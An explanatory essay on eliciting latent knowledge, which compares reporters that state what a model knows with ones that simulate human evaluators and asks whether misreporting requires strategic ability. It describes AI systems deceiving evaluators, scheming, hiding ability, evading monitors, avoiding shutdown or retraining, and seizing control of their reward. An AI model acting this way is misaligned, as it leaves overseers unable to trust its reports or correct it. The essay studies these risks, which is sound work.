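# Whether an AI System Needs Strategic Ability to Misreport What It Knows

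## The reporter, what it could learn, and what counts as strategy

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is to get a system to report what it knows when the people questioning it cannot check the answer. AI systems learn to answer questions partly through training in which people mark answers as good or bad and the system shifts towards the good ones. But people can only approve what looks right to them, so a system may learn to give the answer they would believe, even where its own predictions depend on something else being true. Researchers disagree about what this requires. Some expect ordinary training to produce it, with nothing in the system that resembles an intention to mislead. Others think the serious cases need strategic ability, meaning roughly that the system can recognise that it is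 in training, has something to gain from a false answer and plans accordingly. The disagreement matters in practice because one plan for making advanced AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the research before they are able to deceive anyone.

Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses in its predictions but does not state, and that its questioners cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. The operator receives both feeds but cannot interpret the laser readings, which appear to her as a cloud of points. The drone's software may be able to use those readings to infer the size and shape of whatever is in front of it.

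### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would show next. People judge whether such videos look good, and a model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the model rates highest.

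The score depends on what the video shows, not on whether the diamond is safe. A sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera therefore scores as well as one that protects the real one. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a retelling for outsiders, gives a simpler example in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The observer sees a diamond and rates the outcome as good, so training pushes the system towards helping thieves who use this trick. This would happen even if the system were far cleverer than the thief, because training rewards only good ratings.

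Christiano and colleagues think more cameras would help and are sensible to install, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past the extra sensors too, and the owner is already in a bad position if he has to keep adding sensors to protect his diamond from his own security system.

Their alternative is to ask the system. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, something in its computation must correspond to the tampering. So they add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is happening.

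The reporter also needs training, which requires someone to supply correct answers. The obvious method is to start with easy scenes, in which the AI operating the vault is weak enough that people can follow everything it does and any tampering is blatant. People answer questions about these scenes and train the reporter on their answers, hoping that it will continue to answer honestly about scenes no person can follow. Christiano and colleagues find that hope plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already formed an understanding of the situation and the natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

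### Two reporters that pass the same training

To show what else the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human judge reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. They expect real models to be much messier, but a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and they want a training method that still works if one does.

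The person's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter that people want is the direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. It searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the person's values covers that place, and answers accordingly.

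The human simulator instead uses only the actions and the video from the predictor to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Friedl and colleagues use the broader name "evaluation simulator" because the judge in training doesn't have to be a person.

The difference is easy to write down. Let w be a way the world might be, P(w) the probability that the predictor gives it, and v(w) what a person would observe in it. Let H(A | v) be the probability that a person who observed v would give to some claim A, say that the diamond is in the room. The two reporters then give these answers for the probability of A:

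- Direct translator: the sum of P(w) over every world w in which A is true.
- Human simulator: the sum of P(w) × H(A | v(w)) over every world w.

Christiano and colleagues write code for both reporters in a toy universe, the Game of Life, which is a grid of live and dead cells. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. The second sum doesn't include whether A is true in w, so the actual state of the world affects the human simulator's answer only through what a person would see of it.

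The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a page on its contest for solutions, describes two worlds with identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera so that it still appears to be there. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds because a person seeing the same observations would, while the direct translator's answer depends on whether the diamond is actually there.

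Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical version. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the planned actions include repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, so given that step it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe. A person can notice the step but does not see its significance, and would give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each. Asked about tampering, the direct translator therefore answers 49%. The human simulator answers 25%, because half of the predicted futures show a diamond, and a person looking at one of those would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Asked whether the diamond is really safe, the direct translator answers 1% and the human simulator again answers 25%.

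In the easy training scenes, people understand what happened, so what they would say matches what is true, and both reporters get perfect scores. Good answers in training therefore cannot show which reporter the system has learned. Training may even favour the human simulator, because the simulator also reproduces people's mistakes.

### When a model knows better

A wrong answer is a misreport only if the system knew better. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have a formal definition of knowing, but they look for cases that meet three conditions. First, the model understands the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. Second, its answer is unambiguously false and concerns something concrete that a person could easily grasp. Third, the model knows that the answer is false, which is most likely when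 it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

A longer list in an appendix makes the last condition stricter. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the fact in question and improve the model's predictions. The predictor's output on the particular case must also fit the actual world much better than it would fit a world in which the false answer was true. A predictor meets these conditions if it forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has worked out that a fake will be on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues exclude borderline cases. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, it would be unclear whether the diamond was still there, so they would not count an odd answer as a failure by the reporter.

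They offer these as informal signs and leave the final decision to human judgment. That is a loose standard for a technical problem, but it does little harm as long as the examples are as clear as the stolen diamond.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty more strictly and separate it from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system observes. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if Pr(Y = y | observations) is at least as large as Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible value y′, with both probabilities taken from the system's model. A system with false beliefs can therefore give an honest answer that is wrong. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model and the real world have the same variables, so they set aside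 the mismatch of concepts that made the direct translator necessary.

Both accounts leave out purpose. Christiano and colleagues say the questions they care about concern the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". It also matters which part of the system has the knowledge. In the SmartVault it is the predictor, and a human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions. The system as a whole knows that the diamond is gone, but the part that produces the answer may do nothing with that fact. This is quite different from a person lying, and whether the comparison is useful at all depends on what one means by strategy.

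### Four meanings of "strategic"

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The chatbot could produce the same sentence for different reasons. It may lack the information and produce something plausible. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call the misleading output "behavioral" deception when it is a side effect of training and "strategic" deception when the system selects it to advance an objective. They treat the two as ends of a scale.

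When people discuss whether misreporting needs "strategic capability", they may mean any of four abilities by the term, and a system could have one without the others.

The most modest ability is modeling the evaluator, which means predicting what the evaluator will believe or approve. A human simulator has this ability by construction, since it consists of little else. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a "myopic" way of "playing the training game". It finds the most convincing answer to each question separately and does nothing to keep its stories consistent across questions. The phrase describes a calculation about what a person would conclude from a video, although it sounds like cunning.

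Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being trained, tested or used. A system could predict very well what a person would say about a video without any information about its own training. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They think most sycophancy today is plausibly a by-product of training, but a model with enough situational awareness might agree because it represents that agreement leads to good ratings. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) worry that a deceptive system with situational awareness could target the safety tests themselves, for instance by acting helpfully only until people deploy it.

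Another element of strategy is a goal that the false answer serves. Having such a goal is easy to confuse with having been rewarded for such answers in training. Training that rewards approval can produce a system that gives approved answers out of something like habit, without pursuing approval or anything else. Before calling a case strategic, Shi and colleagues want functional evidence of an objective, and evidence that the system represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective and selects its output on that basis.

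Those further requirements amount to planning, where the system gives the false answer because of the effect it will have. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to show how much deception happens without planning. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs off to play, may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff differs because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. To place the dog on this scale, Smith and colleagues would look at what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests habit.

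AI systems raise the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained with rewards to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. A plan to conceal the bias could explain this, but so could a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex because the setting was so narrow, but they would want to investigate before saying so with confidence.

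Definitions of deception differ in how much of this they require. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and they exclude a model that says what it knows to be false without deceptive intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, instead defines deception by its effects. The signal has to produce a false belief and an outcome that benefits the system, whatever the intention. "Misreporting" is more neutral and covers any answer that departs from what the system knows. Misreporting is strategic when the system knows the answer is false and gives it for its effect, in pursuit of a goal. This takes some planning. It also takes situational awareness if the aim is to get through training or a test, though perhaps not if the aim is only to sell someone a supplement.

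On one view, a system needs only a model of the evaluator to misreport what it knows. It can come to do so by default generalization, where training carries a behaviour over to new cases without anyone, including the model, aiming for it. On the opposing view, misreporting becomes dangerous only once a system also has situational awareness, goals and the ability to plan, and AI systems may become useful for alignment research before then (the race argument).

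## The argument that misreporting needs no strategy

People who think misreporting needs no strategy start from the fact that training labels, the answers people supply or approve, record what somebody believed. When that belief is false, the system is trained on the belief rather than the truth.

### From the instrumental policy to the human simulator

Christiano had been working on this problem under different names before the SmartVault report. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes an early version. Suppose developers train a model to reduce a loss function L(x, y), a number that measures how bad the output y is for the input x. They can build this function only from things they can check. The model might then learn to produce, for any input x, whichever output y makes L(x, y) smallest. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. Its answers are correct where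 developers can check them and merely plausible everywhere else.

In posts from 2021 he contrasted the instrumental policy with the intended policy, which looks up the answer in the model's picture of the world and puts it into words. In one example, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next. Suppose it can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. Under the intended policy, it mentions the blackmail when asked. Under the instrumental policy, it gives the answer that the people who wrote the training data would have given, so it doesn't mention the blackmail if the blackmailer would have deceived them too.

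Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, the people who write the labels make predictable errors, and the instrumental policy, unlike the intended one, reproduces them. Second, if a model already predicts people as part of its task, reusing that ability may be easier than learning how its own concepts correspond to human language.

These posts use strategic language fairly freely. Christiano described the instrumental policy as gaming the loss function. A model that does this in the full sense has to represent the process that generates its training data, which is already some situational awareness. He also thought the idea was close to deceptive alignment, the worry that a model behaves well in training to gain influence later, although he was often thinking of models that game the loss for its own sake.

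The human simulator in the December 2021 report needs less than this. It calculates what a person would conclude without referring to a loss, a label or a training run. Christiano and colleagues explain in an appendix why they moved away from the earlier picture, in which the reporter borrows the predictor's model of people. A reporter that models people by itself is a simpler counterexample and rests on fewer assumptions. The argument therefore lost the premises closest to strategy as it developed.

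### Labels with errors and labels without

The later version is short. People label a set of scenes, and either they make mistakes that follow a pattern or they don't.

If people mislabel some of the training examples, a reporter that predicts what people would say (a "human simulator") matches the mistaken labels, while a reporter that tells the truth is penalised on them. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the reporter towards the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues remark that the simulator is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since a person watching videos produced them.

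If people make no such mistakes, the two reporters fit the data equally well, as they did in the easy vault scenes, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their internal numbers to lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter this method would find.

Suppose labellers answer 10,000 questions about whether the diamond is in the vault and get all but 200 right. In those 200 cases, the light is dim and a thief has left a glass copy on the pedestal, so the labellers write that the diamond is there. The predictor can tell glass from diamond, so the direct translator disagrees with those 200 labels and scores 98%. The human simulator has learned that people mistake glass for diamond in dim light, so it matches all 10,000 labels.

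Now suppose someone corrects the 200 labels and trains again. Both reporters score 100%. The developers then use the system on 1,000 new questions, and in 300 of these someone has tampered with the camera in a way that no person could detect. Assuming the predictor always knows what happened, the direct translator answers all 1,000 correctly and the human simulator answers 700 correctly.

| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
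|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training questions, 200 labels wrong by a learnable rule | 98% | 100% |
| The same questions, 200 labels wrong at random | 98% | 98% |
| The same questions, no wrong labels | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 new questions with 300 undetectable deceptions, compared with the truth | 100% | 70% |
| The same new questions, compared with what people believe | 70% | 100% |

The row on random errors shows why the pattern matters. If labellers make mistakes on 200 questions for no discernible reason, a model of the labellers cannot predict which ones. The answer a person is most likely to give to each question is still the true one, so both reporters lose the same 2%. A model could memorise the 200 mistakes, but that would not help it with new questions.

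The problem would be hard to notice because people who graded the new answers by their own judgment would conclude that the human simulator was always right and that the direct translator was wrong three times in ten (bottom row).

No step in this example involves a goal, and the reporter doesn't need to know that it is in training. Training finds regularities in the labels, and the dim-light rule is one of them. The version with corrected labels doesn't even contain a mistake to copy. The reporter learned a way of answering that had always worked, and was then given 300 cases where it fails.

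The example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because another reporter could also match all 10,000 labels in the first row. This reporter would tell the truth except when it finds glass in dim light, where it would copy the labellers. It would still reveal most of the 300 tampered scenes. Christiano and colleagues set aside arbitrary exceptions, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because they think realistic training methods would discourage them. The dim-light exception is harder to set aside because it helps the reporter match the labels. Learnable errors therefore rule out a reporter that is honest on every question, but they do not by themselves ensure that training produces one that simulates people on every question. A reporter can easily store a single rule as an exception, but if labellers make hundreds of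 unrelated kinds of mistake, a general model of the labeller is probably a simpler way to capture them.

### How many errors matter

Strictly, the argument from errors needs only one systematic mistake in the labels. But Christiano and colleagues expect that, in practice, a training method that favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect would still favour it when a few were wrong, because the small gain in score from matching the wrong labels would not outweigh the method's bias towards honesty.

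They say the margin depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn honest reporting, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 does no harm. The invented example's error rate is 1 in 50, far outside the margin. If training takes a billion examples, they would want an error rate of around one in a billion, and they think even this may be achievable with enough care.

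They suggest several ways to do this. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, instead of training the model to reproduce exactly what people say. Training would then reward the model less for copying accidental details of people's wording and emphasis. An AI critic could point out ways in which a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases. And if a handful of labels causes the model to simulate people, those labels should have an unusually large influence on its answers in disputed cases, which developers could use to find them and then recheck or discard them.

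Christiano and colleagues therefore treat label errors as the easier half of the problem. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, for the opposite emphasis. He seemed tentatively optimistic about dealing with such errors in the machine learning of the time, but he expected this to fail for sufficiently powerful systems, because the best possible predictor of a set of labels will always model the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues think the tie is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle, because careful work can reduce the number of errors but the tie remains even when there are none.

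### Labels from someone who knows more

The tie exists because the labels contain only what a person watching the video could have supplied. An obvious remedy is to get labels from someone with more information, and Christiano and colleagues consider several versions of this.

In one, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one. An observer checks a few others, finds nothing wrong and concludes the diamond is safe. If the operator writes the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this question wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the two no longer tie.

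But another reporter, which answers as a person would after patiently checking all hundred weaknesses, also matches the operator's labels. It does as well as the direct translator on everything the operator can devise, yet it fails when the vault's AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues find the same pattern when AI assistants teach the operator new science. The labels improve enough to rule out the first simulator, but a simulator of the better-informed labeller still matches them. The failures move to harder cases, which is some improvement but not the guarantee they want.

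Recent training methods start from the same reasoning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to give a model an honest persona that draws on what the model knows. Its appendix warns that if someone who saw only the model's output could have produced the training data, the model will most easily learn to simulate that reviewer. The method therefore has an outside model write the data using extra information, namely two sets of instructions, one biased and one not, and which response came from each. This resembles labelling by the operator, and the objection from 2021 applies in principle, since the persona could learn to predict a reviewer who knows about the instructions. How much that matters in practice depends on how often the model knows something this reviewer would miss.

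*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make use of the simulator instead. Developers train the model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and tell it how good the oversight is in each case. They can then ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would accept. However, no ideal evaluator supplied any labels, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates beyond the best oversight it met in training. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a slightly more careful person would accept.

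### The argument as mathematics

The reasoning so far is informal and may depend on how Christiano and colleagues set up their vault. Friedl and colleagues restate it with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show which variables influence which others. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score that training tries to maximise. An arrow into a square means that the system has that information when it makes the decision.

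The running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram can have no arrow directly from sunshine to the score. They can check and reward answers about rainfall, but they cannot do this for sunshine.

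An "agent" in this framework is a rule that assigns a way of answering to every possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable if, for each change, the way of answering it assigns earns the highest expected score. For example, suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

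Developers usually cannot read a system's own model of the world, so they cannot directly reward honesty, which depends on that model. They can reward true answers when they can check them. Friedl and colleagues show that this is often equivalent to rewarding honesty, because an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones once it is capable enough and its observations settle the question.

Rewarding truth encourages honesty even when the observations are not conclusive. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If an infallible video review rewards him for each correct call, he does best by always saying what he thinks most likely. The difficulty comes from evaluators who can be wrong.

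To represent this, Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. Let Y be the true answer, E the answer the evaluator believes and D the answer the system gives. The system scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training,

- the value of E that is most probable given what the system observes

differs from

- the value of Y that is most probable given what the system observes.

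This generalizes the dim-light rule. It also excludes random slips. An evaluator who errs unpredictably 2% of the time is still most likely to answer any given yes-or-no question correctly, so the two values agree.

The first result, Theorem 5.1, states that when training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The score is highest when the system's answer matches the evaluator's, so on a question where the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the mistaken answer has the best chance of matching. A robustly capable agent gives the best-scoring answer by definition. Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that agents this capable must have learned an accurate model of their environment. The agent therefore gives an answer that is less probable than the truth according to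 its own model.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is right about everything in training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues compare two scoring rules, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two rules reward the same answers in training, so an agent that always does what the second rule rewards is also perfect by the first rule during training. Outside training, it gives the mistaken answer wherever the evaluator would be mistaken. If the training procedure could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could produce this one.

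They illustrate this with a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every one right. The system then receives code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. Saying whether the code is correct and saying what the engineer would say were both perfect policies in training, but they give different answers on this code.

Friedl and colleagues add that, although they use the word "agent", their results apply equally to non-agentic systems, such as the Scientist AI proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. This bears directly on whether misreporting needs strategy.

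The paper classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation and describes the system as pursuing the wrong goal, but it defines pursuing a goal entirely through behaviour. A system pursues a goal in this sense if its answers are the best ones according to some scoring rule. The strategic misreporter described earlier has to represent the effect of a false answer and give the answer to produce that effect. Neither proof requires this, and neither excludes it. A system that agreed with its evaluators as part of a plan would satisfy the definition of an evaluation simulator just as well as one that did so from something like habit.

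### How much the theorems establish

The theorem about error-free training shows only that such training may produce an evaluation simulator. Its main condition is that training is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of them. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that condition. The informative part of the proof is that the simulator ties with the honest agent when the feedback is perfect.

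Real training procedures are probably not indifferent. Gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others, and developers can add preferences, for instance by penalising complicated or slow reporters. The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem in stating that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that rewards only behaviour but arrives at the honest reporter every time because the model's structure makes that reporter easier to reach. It does mean that anyone relying on such a procedure needs some reason to believe it favours the honest reporter, since indifference depends on what the developers know.

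Christiano and colleagues say openly that their argument is about what could happen. They describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a world where it fails, and a single plausible failure is enough to reject the strategy. They use this standard because they want methods that work however capable AI systems become. Judging what will probably happen requires different evidence. In 2021 Christiano's impression was that a large share of the optimists in machine learning expected sufficiently capable models to generalise to honest reporting. The equal-score argument gives these optimists no reason to change their minds, though it does show that their expectation rests on something other than the training scores.

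The theorem about learnable mistakes is stronger but applies only to ideal agents. In the invented example, the direct translator that scores 98% is not optimal, so the theorem does not cover it, and no real model is optimal under every change in its environment. A real system might settle on honest reporting with a slightly worse score, which would be an example of the margin that Christiano and colleagues hope for.

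This offers limited reassurance, because training is meant to close gaps like the one between 98% and 100%. If better models close it by learning how their evaluators go wrong, misreporting of this kind should increase with capability, at least where the labels contain systematic errors. Experiments can test that prediction, whereas the equal-score argument gives no basis for predicting which reporter will appear. Real evaluators are also worse than the one in the diagram. Friedl and colleagues give their evaluator a correct model of the world and limit only what it can observe, an assumption they call overly optimistic. People also reason badly about things they can see, so a model has more errors to learn.

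The learnable-mistakes theorem also inherits some technical conditions from the work of Richens and Everitt. It holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score in which the best way of answering changes with the circumstances, and it requires that the answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the score. A person who lies strategically usually wants the lie to change what happens next, for example by telling the owner that the diamond is safe so that nobody goes to look. Such a plan would gain nothing in the theorem's setting, because the answer can affect the score only by matching or failing to match the evaluator, yet the optimal agent still misreports. This makes the theorem about as clear a case of misreporting without strategy as one could construct, but the same condition means it does not cover systems whose answers change what their overseers do next, which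 are the systems that worry the other side most.

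## The argument that strategic ability is what makes misreporting dangerous

Someone can accept the whole argument about training labels and still think that misreporting becomes a serious danger only when a system misleads people on purpose. On this view, a reporter that copies its labellers' mistakes gives wrong answers, but it is not working against anyone, so people can keep testing and improving it.

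### Help from weaker systems

Some people who are optimistic about alignment expect very capable systems to learn honest reporting. Christiano and colleagues think that others expect trouble with superintelligent systems but believe developers can get by with weaker ones. Developers would train these with methods that break a task into pieces a person can follow, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. They might also study the models' internal workings to reduce the risk of deception. The weaker systems could then help people reach a more stable position, for instance by solving alignment.

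In a step-by-step version of the bootstrapping argument, people align one system, which helps them align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so nobody ever has to align a system vastly cleverer than its overseers. Each generation's work is harder to check than the last, but more labour is available to check it.

The risk of losing alignment could add up over successive handovers. If each handover independently has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it survives ten is about 82%, and the chance that it survives fifty is about 36%. The chain also relies on later problems resembling earlier ones. A system that is good at stopping models from inventing facts may be no better than any other at stopping them from flattering users.

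Some defenders are more concerned about the first link. People would check an early system closely on some research tasks and less closely on other, very similar ones. These defenders expect good behaviour to carry over to the less closely checked tasks unless the system notices the weaker checks and exploits them. They therefore think that whether to trust the first systems that can compete with human researchers depends mostly on whether those systems will scheme, which roughly means behaving well now in order to gain power later.

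The race argument turns this into a claim about timing. The version below is a reconstruction, put together from pieces that several writers supply:

1. For some period, AI systems will be able to do useful alignment research but unable to deceive their overseers strategically.
2. During that period, overseers can rely on what the systems report.
3. The research done in that period will be enough to align systems that can deceive, or at least to start a chain that gets there.
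4. Developers therefore don't need a way to get honest answers from arbitrarily capable systems before they build the early ones.

Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar argument in *Scheming AIs*. He finds it plausible that there will be a key and perhaps "scarily brief" stage in which AI systems cannot yet escape human control or take over, but can do extremely valuable alignment work if people can get them to do it. However, this stage ends when systems become able to take over, and they might be scheming throughout it. He singles out scheming because it could undermine the research when people most need it. The race argument assumes more, because it requires useful research to come before scheming.

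Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AI systems virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, along with the strategic decisions. It recommends doing this with systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research. The plan requires that these systems not be scheming, but that alone isn't enough, because they must also be sufficiently aligned and effective at the key tasks.

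Christiano and colleagues doubt that the period will last long enough. A method that works for human-level systems may fail soon after systems pass that level, particularly if it depends on their being unable to outsmart people. Clear warnings may also come only when the danger is very close. Christiano and colleagues add that doing some of the research in advance would help even if AI systems eventually do most of it, because people could better decide what to delegate.

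### What scheming requires

A system can be strategic without being a schemer. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, largely with human feedback. She assumes that this training produces an extremely capable model, that Magma races to make it as powerful as possible, and that the company takes only basic safety measures. She makes the last two assumptions to explore what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent an AI takeover, and doesn't present them as predictions.

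Alex understands that it is a model in training and knows what its evaluators reward. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training it in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the earth goes round the sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by saying so. The evaluators' error is the kind of learnable mistake that Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers, but here the system also understands why the false answer earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators while knowingly disregarding what they want whenever that earns more reward.

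She does not regard such dishonesty as an existential threat in itself, since students, employees and politicians do similar things all the time. She worries about what it leads to after Magma has many copies of Alex doing research that people can no longer follow. Once the copies are powerful enough, they would get more reward by seizing control of whatever determines it than by continuing to please people.

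Carlsmith separates models that want reward for its own sake from schemers, which seek it as a means to power. A schemer in his sense has to meet three requirements:

- **Situational awareness.** For Carlsmith this includes knowing what the training rewards and roughly how the world works.
- **A goal that reaches beyond the episode.** An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. A schemer cares about what happens afterwards.
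- **A reason to play along.** It believes that getting reward now will bring more power later, for itself or for other AI systems, and so serve its goal.

Suppose developers train a model to help scientists, but it learns to follow its own curiosity even when this is harmful or dishonest. If it cares only about the current episode, it will follow its curiosity in a test despite the bad score, and the testers will see the problem. If it wants to keep following its curiosity indefinitely, it may reason that testers who saw this behavior would shut it down or retrain it, and so behave well until the test is over. A model that doesn't know it is in training has no basis for that reasoning.

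Carlsmith's gut estimate is that substantial scheming has about a 25% chance of occurring if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat more capable than humans. He is concerned mainly because scheming may be a good way to gain power. If it is, a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme and so perform well in training, whereas the goals that produce the same performance without scheming are much more specific.

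He also gives reasons for doubt. Schemers must spend effort working out how good behaviour serves their goals and looking for chances to defect, which may lower their scores. Training may keep changing a model's goals even when it behaves well, so playing along might not protect them. Before a model has situational awareness, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward.

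These doubts help the race argument. A schemer needs several things that a human simulator doesn't, and any of them might arrive late.

### Why holders of this view rank strategy first

A schemer is as hard to tell from an honest system by its training scores as a human simulator is, and Christiano and colleagues think similar techniques might help with both problems. The argument that schemers are more dangerous therefore depends on what happens when people test, correct and use the system.

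Apollo Research's *science of scheming* contrasts obvious misalignment, which people can detect and fix, with a capable schemer that passes evaluations and follows instructions under monitoring. An invented example shows how much this could matter. A system gives false answers to 3% of questions, and its overseers check a random sample of 100 answers to questions where they can find out the truth. If the false answers are unrelated to the checking, the overseers have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose the system recognises nine checks out of ten and answers those truthfully. Its rate of false answers stays at 3% on unchecked questions but falls to 0.3% on checked ones, which reduces the overseers' chance of finding one to about 26%.

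Correction may also backfire. When people find an unplanned error, they can add better examples and train again, though this doesn't guarantee a cure. If Magma catches Alex in a failed attempt to gain control, the obvious response is to penalise the attempt. Cotra expects that to make Alex more patient, because its best strategy would then be to avoid anything people could later notice and punish. Magma's researchers would see less and less bad behaviour, just as they would if the training had worked, so two people could look at the same record for years and draw opposite conclusions.

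Awareness and planning are not enough for this. Carlsmith points out that a model that wants only reward within the episode will reveal bad behaviour in an "honest test", where testers credibly offer to reward it for doing so. It will also show what it can do. If testers ask it to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on the screen, it has no reason to hold back, because they can see the banana and reward it. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its ability. It might also refuse the honest test's reward because it expects to gain more by waiting.

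The distinction matters particularly for alignment research. A model that seeks approval may write research that looks better than it is. Carlsmith compares this to software that has some bugs because it was designed to impress a boss who knows nothing about software. A schemer's research would be more like software designed to embezzle the company's money without the boss noticing. He accepts that a weak supervisor could miss both problems, but the schemer's work is designed to cause harm.

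A schemer can also choose when to fail. Copies of one model might all behave well until a takeover looked likely to succeed, so overseers would have no small failures to learn from. Copies can share an unplanned error too, and a trick that fools one human simulator would probably fool its other copies. But the simulators would fail whenever someone used the trick, including when little was at stake.

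If people caught a schemer, they could study it and use it as a warning to others. Carlsmith thinks this might make schemers at roughly human level wary of any sabotage, especially if people are setting traps for them. Such a schemer might do useful research for quite a long time.

### Whether the period is still open

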